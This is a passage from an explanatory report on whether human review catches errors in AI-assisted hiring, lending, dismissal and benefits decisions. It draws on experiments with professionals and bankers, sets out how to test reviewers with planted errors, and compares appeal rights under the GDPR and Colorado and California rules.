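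Anthropic applied that requirement to outputs that reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A lender that gives applicants a chatbot's decision seems to be covered, but it is less clear whether the requirement covers an employer whose recruiters use the model internally to rank CVs. Both companies can change their terms at any time, so a deployer should check the current versions.

These policies can apply where the law does not, since the developer can set one rule for customers in every country. But they protect applicants weakly, because an applicant is not a party to the contract and may not know which model the employer used. The developer can cut off a customer it finds breaking the rules, but it cannot easily check whether a recruiter read a CV before rejecting the applicant.

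None of the laws or policies above sets a minimum detection rate. A reviewer who opened all 2,000 dismissal files and confirmed every recommendation might satisfy a rule requiring a person to make the final decision, but the 40 workers would still lose their jobs. The rules are most useful for requiring that someone be able to step in, and a deployer still has to find out whether that person catches errors.

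### Should some decisions always have a human?

Following the formula can lead to results that many people would find unacceptable. With a 2% error rate and the rates above, reviewing dismissals costs about €580 more per case than it saves. An employer that acted on this would dismiss 40 people by mistake without anyone checking their files.

Some laws require human involvement in certain decisions, regardless of the cost. According to France's data protection authority, the CNIL (2024), French law does not allow court decisions based on automated processing. It also requires human intervention in decisions that significantly affect a person's life, with some exceptions. In a milder resolution, the Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, recognised the importance of letting people request timely human review of significant automated decisions.

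The argument for such rules is partly about respect. Someone about to lose her job should be able to explain herself to a person who can understand her and will take responsibility for the decision, even if the system never makes a mistake. The formula also lets an employer weigh her loss against its own savings, as if it made no difference who loses and who gains.

The €580 loss depends on a moral choice to count a euro lost by a dismissed worker the same as a euro lost by her employer. If the worker's euro counts a little more than twice as much, the benefits of review exceed its cost. There is a good case for that weighting, because €50,000 can be several years' savings for a worker and a minor expense for a large company. The employer also supplies most of the estimates and has an interest in making review look like a waste of money.

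A right to a human decision can greatly burden other people while doing very little for the person concerned. If a benefits agency must have an officer approve every claim, people who are plainly entitled to the money may wait weeks for it. A worker gains nothing from a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on her file, or from the kind of token review that the Amsterdam court criticised at Uber.

The objection to deciding without a human is strongest when the decision goes against someone and depends on her conduct or circumstances, as in a dismissal or a fraud finding. Her own account may change the answer, and an accusation is hard to bear if nobody will listen. The objection is much weaker for favourable decisions, since few people would insist that a human approve their loan. Refusing a small loan probably doesn't always require a human decision either if the applicant can easily apply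 to another lender, although she should be able to ask for one.

For dismissals, an employer should require at least a human decision and use the formula to design the review. Suppose the employer replaces the €100 file check with a €200 review that includes an interview, raising the detection rate to 80% and cutting the wrongful override rate to 2%. If the error rate stays at 2% and everyone's euros count equally, each review gains €208 instead of losing €580.

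## Does human review catch wrong decisions?

Human review catches some wrong decisions, but not reliably enough for a deployer to assume it works. The detection rates in the earlier worked examples were invented, and experiments suggest that real ones can be low. In two large experiments, people who were free to reject an AI's advice still made more biased choices when the advice was biased. In another experiment, bankers departed from an AI's recommendations almost 33% of the time without improving accuracy.

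The same reviewer can make two opposite errors, even on the same day. Automation bias leads reviewers to accept wrong advice, which lowers the detection rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment, raises the wrongful override rate.

### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a three-stage experiment to test whether people who work in banking and human resources (HR) would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

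In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. In the hiring version, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the lending version, each received a loan worth €4.30, which an imaginary project tripled, and decided how much to repay.

The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The generic models were right about 91% of the time and the fair ones about 85%, but the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants.

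That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in the two countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on every characteristic. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that relying on theirs would not. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done, and averaged €6.00 in HR and €4.40 in banking.

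The professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality did not decrease. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

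People can ignore advice so often and still absorb its bias. Suppose an HR manager sees 1,000 pairs of equally good candidates, each with one man and one woman, and picks the woman in 520 of them. (This and the other worked examples below are invented.) With an AI that recommends the man every time, she picks the woman in 460. The AI has changed only 6% of her decisions, but every change went against a woman. Her override log would still look like evidence of vigorous oversight, because she rejected the AI's advice 460 times.

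The professionals also had their own biases. Germans and Italians both tended to say they preferred applicants of their own nationality. These stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups, so neither AI reduced their influence. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

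Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the reviewers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports this, but frequent rejection is useful only if reviewers reject bad advice, and these reviewers did not reject discriminatory advice more often than other advice.

The tasks were much simpler than real hiring or lending. The work was adding up numbers, nobody risked a career or a bad debt, and a few euros may not have been enough to make people think hard. A real loan officer might be more careful, or might defer more because a mistake could hurt her chances of promotion.

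### When people followed the AI

In an American experiment, people's choices matched biased advice much more closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed choices by 528 people from an online panel (coincidentally the same as the number of European applicants). Each participant worked through up to four hiring scenarios, drawn from 16 high- and low-status occupations.

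In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified; two were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so the researchers discarded 345 trials in which someone picked him. They discarded another 429 because of an error in how often the simulated AI recommended each group, which left 1,526 trials.

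Since participants had to pick three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate chose a majority from one group. For high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI recommendations | Chance that most of the people chosen were white |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| 74% favour white candidates | 75% |
| All favour white candidates | 90% |
| 74% favour the other group | 25% |
| All favour the other group | 9% |

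When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from its recommendations. They resisted only slightly when it was extremely biased. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, although participants followed the extremely biased recommendations a little less.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Among those who said its recommendations were not important to them, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes changed their choices by about 4 percentage points on average, while extreme bias in the opposite direction changed them by about 49 points. They may have noticed the familiar kind of discrimination and missed the unfamiliar kind. An employer therefore can't ask its recruiters whether they rely on an AI and trust the answer.

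### What could explain the difference

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Joint Research Centre | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | People from an online panel |
| Candidates | Differed in education, income, interview score and other ways | About equally qualified |
| Warning about bias | Yes, for the generic AI | No |
| Pay | Depended on the chosen applicant | A fixed fee |
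| What they saw | Grades for each characteristic and overall | CVs and recommendations |

The candidates' qualifications are probably the most important difference. When four people are equally good, the employer loses nothing by following the AI, and a participant in a hurry can use its recommendations to break the tie. Someone who accepted both of the AI's picks from one group and added any other qualified candidate would have chosen a majority from that group. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that people would choose a weaker candidate because an AI told them to. In the European experiment, the applicants differed on characteristics that the professionals had just ranked by importance, so the professionals had their own reasons to disagree with the AI.

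Professional experience, the warning and performance pay may also have encouraged participants to decide more independently of the AI. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed its bias. But the warning in the European experiment did not stop the generic AI from affecting choices. Neither experiment can separate these explanations. A researcher could separate them by giving HR professionals both equally and unequally qualified candidates, and warning a random half of the professionals.

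If ties are the explanation, bias would do the most damage in close decisions. The hypothetical employer's 50th and 51st applicants are probably almost equally good, so a recruiter who reads both CVs has little reason to dispute the AI's order. If the AI consistently puts older people just below the cut-off, her review might never correct the pattern, even if she would reject an absurd recommendation.

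Neither experiment tested advice in which a language model argued for its recommendation. Wilson and colleagues based their simulated AI's moderate bias on three language models that match CVs to job descriptions, but participants saw only which candidates it recommended. A chatbot that writes a fluent paragraph about a candidate's weaknesses gives a recruiter more claims to check, but it may also be more persuasive. An employer that uses such a chatbot should test its recruiters with that kind of advice instead of relying on a figure from either experiment.

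### Bankers who used AI advice

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran a study with experienced bankers and real loans at a large German savings bank, reported in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. They trained an AI on more than a million past loans from a peer-to-peer platform, where members of the public lend to one another. The AI estimated the risk of default and recommended whether a customer should invest in a loan. Although this is investment advice, an underwriter's main job is also to judge whether a borrower will repay.

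In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, drawn at random from 24. They saw the same seven facts that the AI used, including the borrower's income, occupation and reason for borrowing. For each loan, they gave a recommendation, saw the AI's risk rating, and then gave a final recommendation. The researchers picked two answers at random and paid €10 for each correct one.

The bankers moved closer to the AI's rating after seeing it, but their final recommendations still differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower than the AI's, a gap that could be due to chance. Giving a banker the final say did not improve the quality of the advice, but Yang and colleagues conclude that it did not compromise it.

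Those averages allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers were right when they disagreed with the AI. They departed from it in about 81 of the 270 final recommendations. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so one side was right in every disagreement. A gap of 3 points means the bankers were right in roughly 36 of these cases and the AI in roughly 45.

If the AI was right about 70% of the time, as it was for the ten loans that the researchers later showed to customers, the bankers corrected about 45% of its errors but overturned about 24% of its correct recommendations. At those rates, having underwriters review the invented lender's declines would do much more harm than good. The estimate is rough because the bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, so they did not always know that they were overriding it, and because they spent only about a minute on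 each loan.

The second half of the study tested how customers responded. For each of ten loans, customers had €100 to invest or keep, with a chance of receiving the real return. The 130 people in the analysis received advice from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from what they believed was a banker alone.

Customers followed the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. On four loans where both sources gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker and 68% of the time with the AI alone. Knowing that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference. A follow-up online experiment suggested that having a human adviser increased emotional trust, but found no evidence that people expected the advice to be more accurate.

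The extra trust helped these customers because the advice was fairly good, but Yang and colleagues warn that it could harm people if the AI is unreliable. The study did not test lending, but the woman refused a car loan may be less inclined to question the decision if the letter says that an underwriter reviewed it, even if the review added nothing.

### What might make review better

These experiments provide better evidence of weaknesses in human review than of ways to fix them. Five changes could plausibly help, but some are better supported than others.

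The best case for human review is that reviewers may have **information the model lacks**. The German bankers had only the information the AI had, and did not improve on its accuracy. Staff at other German banks described cases where an extra fact changed the assessment. For *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending, ten of whom worked for lenders. One described a man who had left his job with a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The money would easily last until then, but the bank's system treated him as having no income.

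An automatic referral system might miss this man. At the banks in the study, a rule-based system showed staff a green light for approval, a red light for refusal and a yellow light when it could not reach a clear answer. Yellow cases went to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently. But if the system clearly classifies the man as having no income, it may show red. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will refer unusual cases, since it may not detect them. One of the banking experts said online application forms often have no box where customers can explain their circumstances. Adding one, and having a person read the responses, would be a cheap way to find such cases.

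More information does not guarantee better judgment. An adviser in the same study complained that colleagues refused customers from one industry because an earlier borrower from that industry had defaulted. The interviews contain no error rates, so they can't show whether human reviewers' exceptions helped more borrowers than their prejudices harmed.

**Judging before seeing the output** should make reviewers less likely to anchor on it. Every banker in the savings-bank study worked in this order, so the study had no comparison group. The bankers still moved towards the AI's rating once they saw it, so forming an opinion first does not fully protect reviewers from the AI's influence. Recording first opinions is still useful for measuring that influence, as in the earlier example of the two offices.

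**Review time** ought to affect whether people catch wrong decisions, but none of these experiments varied it. Wilson and colleagues gave participants four minutes, about one for each qualified candidate, because they considered that pace realistic. With twenty minutes, participants might have spotted the bias, or they might still have followed the AI because the candidates were equally good. An employer can test whether more time helps by giving a random half of its recruiters twice as long.

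**Authority to overturn** a decision is necessary but clearly not enough. Participants in both hiring experiments had complete authority, and the AI still influenced them. At work, people may also hesitate to use their authority. The EDPS notes that they may fear the consequences of overriding a system that later proves right. Züger and colleagues found that pay and the treatment of mistakes matter too. An underwriter whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults has a reason to let a decline stand, even if she is allowed to overturn it.

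Participants in the European experiment wanted feedback, saying that without it they could not judge their own performance or the AI's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, but the experiment did not test whether this works.

Ordinary feedback in lending can make review worse. Because lenders rarely learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, an underwriter sees many of her mistaken approvals but almost none of her mistaken refusals, and may become too cautious. The colleagues who avoided a whole industry after one default may have learned this way. Useful feedback has to include refusals that the lender knows were right or wrong.

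Training reviewers about bias has only tentative support. In the American experiment, some participants took an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it beforehand chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the direct comparisons between the groups was statistically significant. Some of the German lending staff believed that their rule-based system was AI, or overestimated what it could do, so it might help to start training with how the system works.

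### How to test reviewers with planted errors

A deployer can test how well its reviewers catch errors by giving them cases with known answers, some with a deliberately wrong AI output. The EDPS describes a study of this kind with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the AI's suggestions were wrong, regardless of their experience.

A lender could run a similar test as follows:

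1. Collect old applications for which it knows whether the borrower repaid.
2. Attach a false recommendation to decline to some of the borrowers who repaid. Leave correct recommendations on other files, including people who defaulted.
3. Mix the files with ordinary work so that reviewers can't tell which are tests. Tell reviewers in advance that tests will happen, and make sure that no test result reaches a real customer.
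4. Count how many wrong outputs the reviewers correct and how many correct ones they overturn.

Suppose the lender plants 200 wrong declines and its underwriters catch 70. The detection rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 42%. In the earlier example, review broke even at a detection rate of about 40%, which falls within that interval. The result suggests that review does more harm than good but does not rule out the opposite.

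A larger test could settle the matter. If the underwriters caught 175 of 500, the rate would still be 35%, but the interval would narrow to about 31% to 39%, entirely below the break-even point.

The lender must also measure wrongful overrides. If the underwriters overturn 10 of 200 correct declines, the rate is 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 9%. That interval includes the break-even rate, which was about 6.6% at a detection rate of 50%, so this result would not settle the question either. A test that planted only wrong declines would be misleading, because an underwriter could get a perfect score by approving everybody.

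An average can also hide large differences between reviewers. If four underwriters each see 50 of the 200 planted errors, two might catch 30 each and the other two only 5 each. The total is still 70, or 35%, but the individual detection rates are 60% and 10%. The usual confidence interval would then be too narrow for predicting how other underwriters would perform, because the lender has tested only four people. It would be more useful for the lender to find out what the first two are doing differently.

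The choice of test cases can easily make reviewers look too good. Borrowers who repaid were once approved by the lender, so their files are probably stronger than those of most people it wrongly declines. An underwriter may quickly notice that refusing someone with a high income and a spotless record makes no sense. Applicants just below the cut-off would be harder and more realistic test cases, if the lender has approved some of them at random.

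The errors should also resemble the ones the system makes. Catching a misread income, an outdated debt and a missing explanation for a career break takes different skills, and an underwriter may catch nearly all errors of one kind and none of another. The lender should therefore report the catch rate for each kind separately. If a test file leaves out facts that the underwriter could normally get by phoning the applicant, the test will underestimate her ability to catch errors.

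If planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers may be more alert than usual. The hypothetical lender can plant wrong declines fairly freely because 20% of its real declines are wrong. An employer whose system recommends the wrong dismissal 2% of the time would need 10,000 cases to plant 200 errors at a realistic rate. The employer may have to accept a smaller or less realistic test and treat the result as the best its reviewers are likely to do.

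Managers should be careful about using the results to punish people. An underwriter who fears a bad score may start overriding anything that looks like a test, which would raise both her detection rate and her wrongful override rate. Showing her the right answers afterwards would give her feedback on mistaken refusals, which ordinary lending cannot provide.

### Can oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

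Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems, because having a human reviewer creates a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

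The experiments above give his argument some support. A bank or agency could truthfully say that a trained professional with full authority had approved every decision, even though the AI's bias still affected the results. Worryingly, the savings-bank study suggests that people may trust the result more because a professional took part. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which discusses the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, also argues that policies calling for a human in the loop are inadequate.

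Companies also have a legal incentive to add a reviewer. Züger and colleagues report the criticism that a company can escape the rules on fully automated decisions by adding a person who only rubber-stamps the system's recommendations. The SCHUFA judgment and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber make this harder in the EU, but somebody usually has to bring a case before a court examines what the reviewer did.

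The main reply is that weak review should be improved. Wilson and colleagues found that people largely reproduced an AI's bias, but they do not recommend removing people from important decisions, because people bring flexibility, accountability and moral judgment. The man with the severance payment needed someone who could understand his situation. Courts and regulators can also enforce a rule that requires a reviewer, and over time they can require that reviewer to do more than sign off.

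Green and his critics are closer than they first appear. He would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get democratic approval before adopting the system. He does not propose letting algorithms decide alone. His argument is strongest against rules that count a reviewer's presence as a safeguard without requiring evidence of what she catches. It is weaker against a rule that requires such proof, although proof costs money and a small employer may have too few cases to produce it.

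Green's proposal concerns governments, and a private lender will not put its credit model to a public vote. But a regulator could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the lender has tested its reviewers on realistic errors. If the reviewers fail, the lender should improve the review or the model, or stop using the AI for those decisions, rather than remove the reviewers and keep the AI.

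## Can an appeal replace review before the decision?

An appeal can replace earlier review if the person can use it in time to recover most of what she lost. Appeals help only the people who make them, but they can also make better use of reviewers, because people who know a decision is wrong are more likely to challenge it and may bring facts the model never had. The German man living on a severance payment could have explained his income in one phone call.

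### What appeals correct and what they miss

Suppose 150 of the invented lender's 3,000 declined applicants appeal. Ninety of them would have repaid and 60 would have defaulted. With the new information, underwriters approve 72 of the 90 and 3 of the 60. Each appeal costs €60 to review, twice as much as an ordinary check. (These figures are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.) With the same costs of error as before, appeals compare with reviewing every decline as follows:

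| | Review of every decline | Appeals only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 3,000 | 150 |
| False declines corrected | 300 | 72 |
| False declines that remain | 300 | 528 |
| Loans approved that then default | 120 | 3 |
| Net gain | €150,000 | €151,800 |

Appeals produce about the same net gain as review before the decision, from a twentieth of the cases, but they leave 528 people wrongly refused instead of 300. That estimate of the gain holds only if a late loan is as useful as a prompt one. If the delay halves the benefit of each correction, the gain falls to about €65,000.

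Appeals can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose that 76 of the 90 wrongly refused people who appeal are from Group A and 14 from Group B, perhaps because people in Group B have less free time or fewer documents. If 80% of the appeals in each group succeed, Group B's false-decline rate rises from 3.7 to about 4.4 times Group A's.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Half of the appeals in this example succeed, although only 20% of the lender's declines were wrong. Another lender might wrongly decline 90 of its 3,000 applicants, or 3%. If all 90 appealed, along with 60 others, it could have the same appeal record. A low success rate is just as hard to interpret, since the rate will be zero if reviewers dismiss every appeal, however bad the system is.

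Real appeal figures have the same problem. If the earlier figures for UK account closures and complaints cover similar periods, fewer than 1 in 100 closures led to a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The 36% success rate among those complaints can't be applied to the other closures, and the figures don't show who complained.

In Michigan's fraud cases, the success rate on appeal was close to the error rate in the agency's full review, but only because most of the findings were wrong, which nobody could have known from the appeals alone.

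To estimate its error rate, a deployer has to check a random sample of the decisions nobody appealed. For loans, this check requires some evidence of whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

### Four conditions for a useful appeal

To benefit from an appeal, a person has to know about the decision, understand the reason for it, be able to act, and still be able to get back what she lost. The four conditions give different results for different decisions:

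| | Refused loan | Filled vacancy | Frozen account | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know? | Yes | She knows she was unsuccessful, but perhaps not that software rejected her | Yes, once a payment fails | Yes |
| Does she know why? | Often | Rarely | Often not, as banks keep fraud checks secret | Usually, but perhaps not which data the employer used |
| Can she act? | Usually | Only if she hears within days | Yes, but she may have no money in the meantime | Yes, but without wages |
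| Can she recover the loss? | Yes, if the purchase can wait | No, unless the employer has another post | The money, but not a missed rent payment | The pay, and perhaps the job |

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues that a person needs to be able to identify the grounds of a decision, investigate what may be wrong and raise an objection that matters. A list of the kinds of data a lender used isn't enough for this. If the lender writes only that it considered an applicant's "credit history", she can't tell whether to look for an error or wait until her file is longer.

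### Notices and disputes in American credit law

American lenders already have to explain refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau that supplied it. She can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors, and the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate.

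This works well for a woman whose file contains someone else's missed payment. It does little for an applicant with a thin file, because everything in the file may be correct. Neither law makes the lender reconsider after the bureau fixes a mistake, so the woman may have to apply again.

Employers that use background reports must give an applicant a copy of the report before they reject her because of it, so she can point out a mistake while the job may still be open.

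### Human intervention under the GDPR

Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because a contract requires it or the person consented, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. This is closer to a real appeal than a credit-report dispute is, because she can challenge the judgement as well as the data.

The right to a second look under Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so an ineffective reviewer can leave a person worse off. If an underwriter was involved enough to take the decision outside Article 22 but still missed the error, the applicant loses this right. The article also doesn't require the organisation to suspend the decision while someone reconsiders it.

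### Colorado's rights after an adverse outcome

Colorado's new law combines notice, correction and human review, and it applies even when a person makes the final decision, as long as the AI output materially influenced it. Companies must tell people beforehand that they use such a system, although a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone on or after 1 January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's act sets out three steps:

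1. Within 30 days, the company describes the decision and the system's role in it. It explains her rights and how she can find out more, including who developed the system and where her data came from.
2. She can ask for the data and correct factual errors. She has no right to correct an opinion, prediction or score.
3. She can ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence available, and may not default to the system's output.

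Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Companies need to follow the adopted wording, but the department's first draft from August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), shows its aims. Under the draft, a company could not explain a refusal by citing its "internal standards". It would have to give the main reasons, disclose any score it relied on and identify any factor that led to automatic rejection.

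The draft would also have covered people whose applications nobody read. In one example, a system picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer sends notices to the other 77. Under the same approach, the hypothetical employer would have to notify all 950 people its ranking eliminated.

Those notices might arrive too late to help. The draft allowed 45 days for a human review, so an applicant who waited 30 days for her notice and requested a review immediately could wait 75 days in total for an answer. The employer will probably have filled the job by then. The draft did require companies to suspend the adverse outcome during correction or review "where possible". According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October version kept the pause while a company corrects data. But an employer can hardly suspend a rejection without keeping the job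 open, whereas a landlord can let a tenant stay for 45 days.

### When may a company refuse the review?

The August draft listed factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of looking at more evidence, the company's size, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. The draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that harm and cost are still factors in the adopted rules, and that a company must support any refusal to review with specific evidence.

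A review could still be very narrow. In the draft's example of a shopper refused a store card, the reviewer has to check that the system worked as intended and that her credit score was below the threshold, but doesn't have to look at the underlying evidence. This would catch a software fault, but it would not help an applicant whom a properly working model refuses for having little credit history. In another example, a tenant's record listed rule violations but omitted that an investigation had cleared her. There, the reviewer has to do more and consider her new evidence, because running the same system again would repeat the mistake.

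Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at the October public hearing disagreed about whether to judge such reviews by their independence and quality or by whether they changed the outcome. The August draft counted a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reversal is weak evidence of that, since a careless reviewer can reverse a correct decision. The draft's requirement to record the evidence and the reviewer's reasons would be more useful, because an auditor could check both reversals and refusals to reverse.

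### What Colorado's law leaves out

A customer whose bank freezes her account over suspected fraud probably gets none of these rights, because the law excludes fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls. People who depend on public benefits may not get them either. The department has said that the law does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), so it would not cover an agency that repeated Michigan's mistakes.

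The law also relies more on appeals than the one it replaced. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that legislators dropped the earlier law's duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and its annual impact assessments. Those requirements could have prevented some errors affecting people who would never appeal.

People can't sue a company under the act for ignoring their rights. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until the end of 2030 he generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). A fix that takes another 60 days comes too late to help an applicant who has already waited 75.

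Enforcement may start after the act takes effect on 1 January, but companies must still comply from that date. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the act. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court decides that motion. He has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months to prepare.

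### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules on automated decisions take effect for existing systems on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Under these rules, a business can offer a human appeal instead of letting people opt out of the automated decision.

An applicant who opts out gets a human decision while the job is still open, whereas one who appeals gets it after a rejection. But with an appeal, she doesn't have to guess whether the system will treat her badly, which may make it the better option for a loan. For a job with one vacancy, the opt-out is more useful, provided the employer reads opt-out applications as promptly as the others.

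### When to appeal, suspend or review first

An appeal is enough when the loss grows slowly and the deployer can undo most of it. This is usually the case when a lender refuses a small loan to someone who can borrow elsewhere, or charges a slightly higher interest rate and can refund the difference. The lender should still review a sample of the cases that nobody appeals, and offer more than an appeal to applicants who urgently need the money.

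If most of the harm comes from waiting, the deployer should suspend the decision during the appeal. In the earlier benefits example, a model flagged 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones. Suppose each claim pays £100 a week, everyone appeals and the appeals take six weeks. If the agency keeps paying, it pays people committing fraud up to £540,000. If it stops, it withholds £2.97 million from honest claimants until their appeals succeed. Continuing to pay is better if delaying a pound does more than about 18p of harm, which is likely for people who have to borrow to buy food.

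Suspension gives dishonest claimants a reason to appeal, but the calculation already assumes they all do. Suspension is harder to justify for a large bank transfer, because a fraudster could empty the account in minutes. The bank can hold the suspicious payment, release enough of the customer's other money for rent and food, and have someone review the case the same day.

Review has to come before the decision when an appeal would come too late or the people affected won't know to make one. A dismissed worker loses her wages at once and may never recover her reputation, so the employer should hear her side before it decides. Hiring also needs prior review, because an appeal can't give an applicant a job that someone else has started. The employer should check some of the 950 rejected applications before it makes any offers. It can still accept appeals afterwards, since they may reveal a fault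 that it can fix before the next round.
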